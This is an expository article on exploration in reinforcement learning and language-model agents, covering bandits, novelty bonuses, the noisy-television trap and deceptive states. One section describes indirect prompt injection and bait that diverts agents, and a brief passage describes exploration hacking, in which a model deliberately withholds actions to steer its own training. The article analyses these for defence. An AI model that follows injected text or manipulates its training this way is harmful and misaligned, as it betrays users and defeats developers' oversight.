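# Exploration as an attack surface in reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

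## Exploration, exploitation and what it means to attack them

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action to learn from the result, and exploitation means taking the action that looks best given what the agent already knows. Every agent that learns from its own experience has to divide its time between the two, whether it is a program learning to play a video game or a language model searching a company's files. Without exploration, it will miss options better than the ones it knows. But an agent that explores may use a decision rule that favours the unfamiliar, and someone who controls what looks unfamiliar may then be able to steer it.

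Suppose someone starts work in a new part of town and finds a decent sandwich shop on the first day. Going back every day guarantees a decent lunch. Trying the other places on the street will mean some bad lunches but may turn up a much better one, and the search is worth more in the first week of the job than in the last. If one of the bad restaurants changes its name and repaints its front every Monday, a diner who likes trying new places will keep trying it and getting the same bad lunch.

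### The two-armed bandit

The simplest mathematical version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that picks one of K arms in each of T rounds. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed probability distribution, but does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. A news site faces this problem when it chooses which headline to show each visitor, with headlines as the arms and a reward of 1 for a click.

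Regret measures how badly an algorithm does. It is the reward lost by not having picked the best arm from the start:

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm the algorithm picks in round $t$, and $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm.

Suppose there are two arms with unknown reward rates. Arm A gives a reward of 1 on half of all pulls, arm B gives the same reward on 60% of them, and all other pulls give 0. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A gives a reward on its first pull and B does not. B's average is then 0 and A's can never fall to 0, so the algorithm never picks B again. Compared with pulling B, each pull of A loses 0.1 on average, or about 100 over a thousand rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive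 Decision Making* (2023) also uses the failure of the greedy strategy to motivate deliberate exploration.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial from numerical rewards, and its actions can change the situation it faces next, unlike pulling an arm in a bandit problem. The agent's current situation is called its state. Each action moves it to a new state with some probability and brings a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, an action is a step in one direction, and the only reward might be a 1 at the exit. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ a little below 1.

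### Three rules for exploring

The crudest remedy for greed is to act at random now and then. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, with $\hat\mu_t(a)$ for the average reward of arm a so far, the agent picks

$$a_t = \begin{cases}\arg\max_a \hat\mu_t(a) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\\ \text{an arm at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon\end{cases}$$

This ensures that the unlucky algorithm above eventually tries B again. But if ε stays fixed at 0.1, the algorithm still pulls A about once in twenty rounds long after learning that B is better, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Shrinking ε over time slows this growth. Slivkins shows that a schedule of roughly $t^{-1/3}$ holds regret to roughly $t^{2/3}$, but considers it a big flaw that the schedule ignores the rewards the algorithm has seen.

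The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, makes use of them. It gives each arm credit for what the agent does not yet know about it:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\left[\hat\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}}\right]$$

The number $n_t(a)$ counts the pulls of arm a so far. The square root is a confidence radius, meaning that the true average is very unlikely to lie further than that from the observed one. Suppose that after 100 rounds the algorithm has pulled A 90 times for an average of 0.5, and B 10 times for an average of 0.4. A scores 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82 and B scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the algorithm pulls B despite its lower average. Every pull of B shrinks B's radius, and if B is worse, the algorithm soon pulls it only rarely. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) recounts that Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that this rule's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of plays,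 and that Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that even the best strategy's regret grows at least that fast.

Neither rule copes well with a large maze. An agent that wanders at random may never reach the exit, and until it does it has no reward to learn from. The usual answer is to add a second reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as the task reward plus a weighted exploration bonus, which in plain notation is

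$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \eta\, b(s,a)$$

where s is the state, a the action, b the bonus and η its weight. The bonus, or intrinsic reward, can be large when the agent's prediction of the next state turns out wrong, or it can be 1/N(s,a), where N counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state.

UCB and the bonus both add a term for the unfamiliar, but in different places. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) points out that UCB considers exploration when the agent chooses an action and leaves the reward estimates unchanged. A bonus is added to the reward itself, so the agent's learned values mix reward with past novelty. As a result, even without an attacker, agents tend to over-explore and can get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states.

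A small bonus can outweigh the task reward if the agent keeps collecting it. With γ = 0.99, a weighted bonus of 0.02 on every step forever has a discounted value of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. If reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent gets a higher return, counting the bonus, by staying in the maze.

An exploration drive is any part of an agent's decision rule that favours an action because its outcome is unfamiliar or informative, separately from the task reward. Examples include the confidence radius in UCB and exploration bonuses. Epsilon-greedy explores without an exploration drive because its random step does not favour any action.

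### Two kinds of uncertainty

The bonus in the maze did its damage because it never faded, and whether a bonus fades depends on the kind of uncertainty it rewards. Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from randomness that no amount of data removes, and epistemic if it comes from ignorance that more data would remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing settles the toss before the coin lands.

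Information theory splits the total into these two parts:

$$H(Y\mid D) = H(Y\mid \theta, D) + I(\theta; Y\mid D)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about an outcome Y given the data D, measured in bits. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew θ, the hidden facts that govern the outcome. The second term is the epistemic part, the information that Y and θ would give about each other. A flip of a coin known to be fair has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. The uncertainty about "kichwa" is also one bit, but it is all epistemic.

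A bonus for prediction error rewards any surprise, without making this distinction. Caron and colleagues note that in a noisy environment, the bonus may keep rewarding an agent for visiting places it already understands as well as possible. Researchers call the classic example the noisy television.

The textbook definition has a gap that matters for exploration. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the training data comes from one place, where labels are fair coin flips, but the question is about another place, where a single hidden bit fixes the label. The formula classes all the uncertainty about that label as epistemic, but a million more samples from the first place would not reduce it, while one sample from the second would remove it. So whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent can do. For example, an encrypted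 file has definite contents, but an agent without the key can't learn them by studying the file.

The border between chance and ignorance also depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it measures a second. The uncertainty that looked like chance was due to ignorance of the second feature. An agent that has not measured that feature cannot easily tell which kind of uncertainty it faces.

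### Language-model agents and prompt injection

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function), and feeds the result into the next prompt.

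Suppose a user asks such an agent to find out why a software test fails. The model reads the request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. It chooses a tool, perhaps one that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the context, which is all the text the model can see. The model reads the longer context and decides whether to call another tool or stop and answer. In reinforcement-learning terms, the context serves as the state, a tool call is an action, and the model supplies the policy. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model's weights stay fixed while the loop runs. Only the context changes. The loop has no exploration bonus or visit count, so if the agent has an exploration drive, nobody can read it off a formula.

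An agent's context mixes text from people it should obey with text from people it should not. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to the way many applications put instructions and outside data into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the attacker types hostile instructions to the model as its user. In the indirect form, someone places text in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, but not what somebody else's agent does.

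An attack can cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers, and the person harmed is often the agent's own user. An injected instruction can change which tool the agent selects, what arguments it passes and how it interprets earlier results, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which text in project files caused it to run arbitrary shell commands during routine work.

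An attacker may be able to divert an agent without giving it instructions. The file name "old_passwords.txt" contains no command, so an agent that opens the file while fixing a test has chosen to do so. Bait is anything in an agent's surroundings that draws its actions away from the task, whether or not someone planted it. Capture occurs when the agent spends actions, tokens (the units of text a model processes) or permissions on bait, to the detriment of its task or its user. NIST lists an injection that instructs a model to do a time-consuming task before answering. A hard puzzle in the same place might waste as much time without containing an instruction, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it.

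### When an exploration drive is an attack surface

Security engineers use "attack surface" for the places where an attacker can get at a system. NIST's *attack surface* entry in its glossary covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For an agent, that includes everything it reads. An exploration drive gives an attacker extra purchase there if three conditions hold:

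1. The agent's choice depends on some property of what it observes, such as how new, surprising or promising a thing looks.
2. An outsider can produce that property cheaply.
3. Following it costs the agent or its user something that matters.

The restaurant with the fresh paint meets all of these conditions, but many cases do not. The random step in epsilon-greedy fails the dependence condition because it comes from the agent's own random numbers, so no change in the surroundings can steer it. UCB is harder to classify. Its confidence radius depends on how often the agent has pulled each arm, which an outsider cannot fake, but UCB also uses each arm's average reward, and an outsider may be able to corrupt the rewards. A bonus for prediction error depends directly on observations.

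An attacker must get material in front of the agent and give it the property that the drive responds to, and it is easy to check the difficulty of only one of these. Getting material in front of the agent often takes little effort. According to the survey of agent security, the attacker only has to place content somewhere the agent will retrieve it, and needs no access to the conversation between agent and user. The difficulty of giving the material the right property depends on the drive. Random noise takes almost no effort to make, but a document that keeps improving the agent's predictions about its actual task takes real knowledge to write, so a drive that responds only to such improvement is harder to exploit.

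Whether the exploration caused harm is the condition most likely to go unmeasured. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file, reads two lines and returns to its task has lost very little, and sometimes such a file will contain the bug it is looking for. Showing that an agent looked at bait is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than showing that its task suffered or that it used a permission it should not have used.

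### Three neighbouring problems

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its own exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. If a model never tries a certain high-reward action, for example, training cannot reinforce that action. This differs from the use of bait because the agent itself does the manipulating and harms its developers, whereas bait influences the agent from outside.

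Attackers can use curiosity too. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds novelty rewards when training a model to write hostile test prompts, because the prompts are otherwise too similar. Such prompts can reveal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its restrictions. Only the attacking model needs to explore.

Reward hacking is the problem most closely related to attacks on exploration. Jang and colleagues describe it as achieving high reward in ways that may be undesired, with no need for intent. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each item it picks up, and so tips out the bin to start again, is hacking its reward without any attacker being involved. An agent that sits in front of random noise to collect a bonus for surprise is also maximising its total reward as its designer wrote it, so this could fairly be called reward hacking too. But the robot's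 behaviour comes from a badly chosen task reward, and noise can trap an agent even when its task reward is perfect.

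## Novelty bonuses and the noisy television problem

A prediction-error bonus should shrink as an agent learns its surroundings, but a noisy television keeps it high. Researchers have known about this problem since 1991 and have proposed several replacements for the bonus. Most of them handle random noise much better, but an attacker who knows which one the agent uses can still exploit it.

### Why the bonus fades in one case and not in the other

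The agent has a model that predicts its next observation. Writing $\hat s_{t+1}$ for the prediction and $s_{t+1}$ for what the agent then sees, the bonus is the squared distance between them:

$$b_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Suppose a maze contains two screens. The left screen always shows 1, and the right screen shows 0 or 1 according to a fair coin flip. The model starts by predicting 0.5 for both, and after each look it moves its prediction for that screen a tenth of the way towards the number it saw. The first look at either screen gives a squared error of 0.25.

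On the left, each look shrinks the gap by a tenth and so multiplies the squared error by 0.81. After ten looks the bonus is down to 0.03, and after twenty it is 0.004. On the right, ones pull the prediction up and zeros pull it down, so it wanders around 0.5. Even a perfect model could only predict 0.5, and it would be wrong by 0.5 every time. If p is the true chance of a 1, $\hat p$ the prediction and Y the number on the screen, the expected bonus is

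$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\hat p)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (p-\hat p)^2$$

Learning drives the second term to zero. The first term does not contain $\hat p$, so learning cannot change it, and for a fair coin it equals 0.25. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version that splits the error into noise, bias (what the model cannot represent) and variance (what it has not yet had enough data to learn). A curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error.

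An attacker does not need true randomness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that missing information, a weak learning algorithm or an overly simple model can cause the same problem. A screen of digits from an encrypted file would work as well as the coin against an agent without the key.

### How large a bonus captures the agent

Suppose the agent is standing in front of the coin-flip screen and knows of an exit 20 steps away. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.95, the bonus has weight η, and there are no other bonuses on the way. The two plans are worth

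$$V_{\text{watch}} = \frac{0.25\,\eta}{1-0.95} = 5\eta, \qquad V_{\text{task}} = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So if η is above about 0.07, the agent does better by watching the screen forever.

The agent's best plan is always either to leave the screen at once or to watch it forever. Watching for $k$ steps and then leaving is worth $(1-0.95^k)\,5\eta + 0.95^k \times 0.36$, which is a weighted average of the value of watching forever ($5\eta$) and the value of leaving at once ($0.36$). A small change in $\eta$ can therefore turn an agent that ignores the screen into one that never leaves it.

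A more patient agent is easier to trap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exit is worth 0.82 and watching is worth 25η, so the threshold falls to about 0.03. The calculation also assumes that the agent already knows about the exit. If it has never found the exit, it has no task reward to compare with the screen's bonus, and any positive weight will keep it watching once the other bonuses have faded.

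The designer can't simply make the weight tiny, because the agent may need the bonus to find the exit in the first place.

### A television in a maze

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace the problem to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote in 1991. In one, he used prediction errors directly as rewards. In the other, he proposed rewarding the agent for errors that shrink over time, because the first method causes trouble in random environments.

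Prediction error became popular again in 2017, when Pathak and colleagues computed it on a summary of each image rather than on its raw pixels. Burda and colleagues then tested this kind of curiosity in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, without giving the agents any task reward. They compared several ways of turning an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Random features come from a neural network with random weights that are never trained. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to infer which action the agent took between one image and the next, so that the features describe what the agent can affect.

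Agents driven only by curiosity collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they used random features. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because game designers are good at arranging novelty to guide players through the game. This matters for security because an attacker who controls part of an agent's surroundings can also arrange novelty to lead the agent elsewhere.

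The noisy television problem didn't appear in the games, so Burda and colleagues set up a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward didn't reach the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel.

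The television drastically slowed learning for both kinds of features, but in some long runs the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Based on the worked example, this may be because a bonus weight below the threshold lets the television delay the agent in finding the goal, but once the agent has found it a few times, the task offers more reward than watching the screen.

### Noise that the agent triggers itself

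The television slowed down agents with inverse-dynamics features, even though these features are supposed to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2024) describes the method. One network turns each image into features. A second predicts the action taken between two successive images from their features, and its errors train both networks. A third predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the squared error of this prediction is the bonus.

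If a television flickers by itself, the picture contains no information about what the agent did. Training therefore doesn't push the features to encode the picture, and the agent earns no bonus for failing to predict something the features leave out.

But suppose the agent holds the remote control. A change of channel is then strong evidence that the agent pressed the button. The network computes the features of each image separately, so to detect the change it has to record something about the picture in both. The features therefore contain information about the picture again, and the third network still can't predict which channel comes next. The features were designed to filter out only things the agent has no control over, and here the agent controls when the picture changes, though not what it changes to.

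Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario and Space Invaders after adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to drive in and out of the maze forever while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would reappear nor when the dynamite would explode.

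The agent's game score went up because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, even though the agent covered less and less of the maze. A developer who watched only the score would have thought exploration was going well.

### Rewarding unfamiliar observations

Random network distillation, or RND, avoids predicting the future altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a target network f with fixed random weights and train a second network, $\hat f$, to copy its output on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus for an observation x is the copying error:

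$$b(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second network has nothing random to learn. Its error is small on observations like those it has trained on and usually large on unfamiliar ones. The coin-flip screen soon stops producing a bonus because it shows only two pictures, and both become familiar.

The method assumes that the second network can represent the target but doesn't generalise too well. If it learned to copy the target perfectly on every input, new inputs would earn no bonus. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback in practice, since the bonus disappears as the second network adapts, and adds that the method depends on choosing good initial weights for the target.

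RND made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues report an average score of 8,152 with RND, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without a bonus. With a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, PPO scored only 400, and the agent got stuck going back and forth between two rooms. The game was set up to occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not reliably predict which room its next step would leave it in.

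After RND agents had collected the rewards they had learned to get, they would jump back and forth over a moving skull or run between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, which would keep the bonus for them high.

The obvious way to attack RND is with a television that never shows the same picture twice. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a 3D maze where the agent carried the television and could choose to see a new image of white noise at any time. RND did worse than PPO without a bonus. Adding a memory of the agent's past prediction errors, so that only a new kind of error earned a bonus, improved RND's score by about 25%. The improved agent scored 0.9, against 0.85 for plain PPO, so leaving out the bonus would have made little difference in this maze.

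Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much time agents spend on such noise. In a four-room maze, they added a number to the agent's observation that changed randomly at every step in one room and stayed at zero in the others. They tested PPO plus an RND novelty bonus against a goal-conditioned method that has no novelty bonus. The goal-conditioned method learns a representation of each state and moves towards states whose representations resemble the goal's. When it searches a place without success, that place's representation gradually becomes less similar to the goal's.

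PPO with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and kept returning there after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of the maze's cells, counting each value of the random number as a separate cell, while the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. The noise had a much smaller effect on task success. It lowered the success rate by about 11% for PPO with RND, from 90%, and by about 8% for the goal-conditioned agent, from 98%. The two agents use different learning algorithms, so the bonus may not account for all of the difference between them.

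The goal-conditioned agent has a weakness too. When Bastankhah and colleagues edited its representations so that one patch of the maze matched the goal, the agent made frequent detours to that patch, even in runs where it went on to reach the real goal. An outsider can't normally edit an agent's representations, but might be able to build a place that the agent represents much like its goal.

### Subtracting the noise

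Another remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and take that part off the bonus. The aleatoric mapping agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues predict both the next observation and the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the error they expect to make. For an observation made up of D numbers, the bonus is

$$b = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j-\hat s_j)^2 - \kappa\,\hat\sigma_j^2\right]$$

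where κ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The agent learns the variance by minimising a loss which, in its simplest form, is

$$L = \frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$$

Predicting a large variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, which is 0.25 for the coin-flip screen. With κ = 1, the bonus for watching the screen is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

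The loss depends only on the size of the errors, not their cause. Errors are also large while the model is still learning a new but predictable transition, and the variance estimate may absorb some of them. That would remove the bonus from exactly the places worth exploring. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will cleanly separate noise from learnable error, and that variance estimates can be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, which an exploring agent keeps encountering. The loss also assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

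The method handled noise well in the paper's own tests. In a gridworld where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values, the noise made an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus visit far fewer states but barely affected the aleatoric mapping agent. In Mario and Space Invaders, the method beat both RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity when the random photographs were present, but did worse than either without them. Its main version uses prediction error on raw pixels, which is a weak basis for exploration.

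Subtraction could also let an attacker use noise to keep an agent away from something. In the two games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set κ to 2, so the coin-flip screen gives a bonus of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. An agent that loses reward whenever it sees noise might avoid a room with a noisy screen at the door. This is an inference from the formula, and they did not test it. Replacing negative bonuses with zero, as they did in the gridworld, would prevent this attack.

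### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's other idea from 1991 was to reward an agent for improving its predictions. This is learning progress, and it deals with noise in a natural way, since nobody gets better at predicting a fair coin. The difficulty has been to measure it cheaply in large neural networks. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, update the agent's prediction model at regular intervals and train a second network, g, to estimate how large an error the previous version of the model would have made. The bonus is the estimated old error minus the actual new one, both as logarithms:

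$$b_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{new}}(o_{t+1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, and MSE the mean squared error. For the coin-flip screen, both terms settle at log 0.25 and the bonus is zero. For the left-hand screen, each update multiplies the error by 0.81, so the bonus is −log 0.81, or about 0.21. Because of the logarithms, the bonus depends on proportional improvement, so cutting an error from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same bonus as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1.

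Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include independent, normally distributed noise, that the bonus is zero only when the model has learned nothing and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. Because this is only a lower bound, the bonus can still be large when the model gains little information.

In a simple test with pictures of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues' bonus fell to zero after about 150 training steps for both predictable and random transitions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it differed between the two kinds of transition. Hou and colleagues also compared several bonuses in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. They added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation, then measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each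 agent reached.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but it beat disagreement by only 6 points in the noisy version, over five runs that varied a great deal. Without noise, it trailed disagreement by nearly 15 points. The poor result for subtracting noise is hard to interpret because that agent explored badly even without noise.

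### Rewarding disagreement and information

Disagreement between models is another way to measure epistemic uncertainty. The designer trains several prediction models on the same experience, starting each from different random weights. With enough data, all of them predict 1 for the left-hand screen and 0.5 for the coin. They still have an error on every flip, but because their predictions match, a bonus for disagreement fades. The models continue to disagree only where data is scarce.

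A plain disagreement bonus can count the same ignorance many times. If an agent plans a route that looks down one unexplored corridor on fifteen successive steps, it gets full credit for each look. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a bonus for conditional information gain, meaning the information a step would add to what the earlier steps of the same plan already provide:

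$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_{<t}^{\top}\,\tilde K_{<t}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_{<t}\right)$$

$K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step t, measured as the average squared distance of the models' predictions from their mean. $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of the noise, summed over the d numbers that describe a state. The last term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already cover. In that term, $\mathbf{k}_{<t}$ measures how closely the disagreement at step t matches the disagreement at each earlier step, and $\tilde K_{<t}$ contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise estimate added to each step's own disagreement.

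Suppose two models predict 0.2 and 0.8 for some outcome, and the noise term is 0.01. Their disagreement is 0.09, so the first step that would settle the question scores log(0.09 + 0.01) = log 0.10, or about −2.3. If the next step would settle exactly the same question, the last term is 0.09²/0.10 = 0.081, which leaves 0.10 − 0.081 = 0.019 and lowers the score to about −4.0. A step that would settle an unrelated question with the same disagreement would still score −2.3. With no disagreement, the score would be log 0.01, or about −4.6.

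Joseph and colleagues assume that a small group of models (five in their experiments) can represent all the models that fit the data. They also assume Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, which is false in a quiet maze with one noisy television. The models' agreement about the television, not the noise term, protects the agent from it.

Joseph and colleagues tested the bonus on twelve tasks, five of which included noise that the agent could trigger. In the three noisy gridworlds, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity fell to almost no successes, while conditional information gain and plain disagreement kept succeeding. Joseph and colleagues describe both as immune to the noise by construction, which seems too strong, because models only agree about a random outcome after seeing enough of it. Plain disagreement lost coverage in the noisy version of a maze that a simulated four-legged robot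 had to explore, as it did in Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test. Conditional information gain kept nearly all of its coverage in the robot maze. A different method did better on one noisy puzzle, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why.

### Learnable but worthless

Subtracting noise, rewarding progress and measuring disagreement are all ways to separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot, but none of them identifies what is worth learning. An attacker who can't use random noise might therefore use learnable material that has nothing to do with the agent's task.

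Suppose the attacker puts up a fixed wallpaper pattern in a side room, and the agent earns the learning-progress bonus of Hou and colleagues. As the agent studies the pattern, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. The total bonus is the logarithm of the first error minus that of the last, or log 100 ≈ 4.6, and after that the room gives no further bonus. Changing the wallpaper in the same room would not help the attacker at first. The error would jump back to 0.25 while the second network still predicted an error of 0.0025, so the agent would get a bonus of about −4.6, cancelling its earlier gain.

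A corridor of new rooms would work better if each room has its own pattern and looks unfamiliar enough for the second network to predict large errors. If the model updates after every step and takes 20 steps to learn each room, the agent earns about 0.23 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, an endless corridor is worth roughly 4.6η. The exit from the earlier example is still worth 0.36, so the agent stays in the corridor if η is above about 0.08, almost the same threshold as for the coin-flip screen under a prediction-error bonus.

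This attack takes more skill than switching on a noisy screen, because the attacker has to keep the patterns at the right difficulty for the particular agent. The agent soon learns patterns that are too simple, and it gets no bonus from patterns so complicated that it can't tell them from noise. If the patterns are too similar, the agent may learn what all the wallpaper has in common and find each new room easier than the last. Still, a computer program could generate endless rooms, and none of them would have to contain anything true or useful.

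Information gain has the same gap. Joseph and colleagues define it as information about a model of the agent's whole environment, which includes the wallpaper. Their correction for repetition only compares steps within one short imagined plan, so the agent would still get a fresh bonus for entering a new room.

All of this is inferred from the formulas, not shown by experiment. Hou and colleagues tested their bonus against random pixels, random numbers and random photographs, and Joseph and colleagues also used random distractors. In the closest test, Bastankhah and colleagues gave their four-room maze a third dimension that the agent could move through freely but never needed. PPO with RND visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, and the goal-conditioned agent visited about 40%. So a novelty bonus may well draw an agent into predictable, useless places, but RND does not measure learning progress,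 and the extra dimension was finite. A direct test would need an agent with a learning-progress bonus, an endless supply of learnable rooms, and a record of how often the agent still reached the exit.

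## Deceptive states and too little exploration

An agent can also get stuck on a real task reward. If it explores too little, it may settle for a small reward nearby and never find a much larger one further away. Giving an exploration bonus less weight protects an agent from a noisy television but makes this failure more likely.

### What makes a state deceptive

An agent seldom knows how good a state really is, so it judges states by signals it can see early, such as the next reward or the distance to a goal. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the value that such a signal suggests for state s, and $V^{*}(s)$ the task reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect from there. A state d is deceptive if the agent could go to some other state s instead and

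$$\hat V(d) > \hat V(s) \quad\text{but}\quad V^{*}(d) < V^{*}(s)$$

Whether a state is deceptive depends on the signal an agent uses to judge its progress. A dead end that passes close to a goal is deceptive for an agent that judges by straight-line distance, but not for one with a map. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. They escape by pushing their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

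Penalties can mislead an agent as well. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and loses reward when it damages itself. At first, exploring leads to damage far more often than to survivors, so the robot may learn not to explore. Similarly, the Atari game Pitfall has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms and takes away a few points for many ordinary actions. Standard reinforcement-learning agents learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

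A noisy television offers no task reward and traps only agents with an exploration drive. A deceptive state can trap agents without that drive, because they pursue task reward and stop exploring too soon.

### A corridor with two rewards

Suppose an agent starts each episode in a corridor. One step to the left gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode. Five steps to the right give a reward of 1 and also end it, but the first four of those steps are uphill and cost 0.05 each. Steps back down are free. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth

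$$V_{\text{left}} = 0.1, \qquad V_{\text{right}} = 0.95^4 - 0.05\,(1+0.95+0.95^2+0.95^3) \approx 0.63$$

Three agents have already found the small reward and value anything they have not seen at zero. If a greedy agent tries one step to the right, it loses 0.05 and finds no reward to offset the loss. It then goes left in every later episode and gets 0.1 instead of 0.63.

An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 also prefers to go left from every cell, but takes a random step a tenth of the time. Half of those random steps go right, so it moves right with probability 0.05 and left with probability 0.95. The chance that it reaches the large reward before the small one is

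$$\frac{19-1}{19^6-1} \approx 3.8\times 10^{-7}$$

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. That is about once in 2.6 million episodes. At ε = 1 the chance rises to one in six, but an agent that always acts at random makes no use of what it learns.

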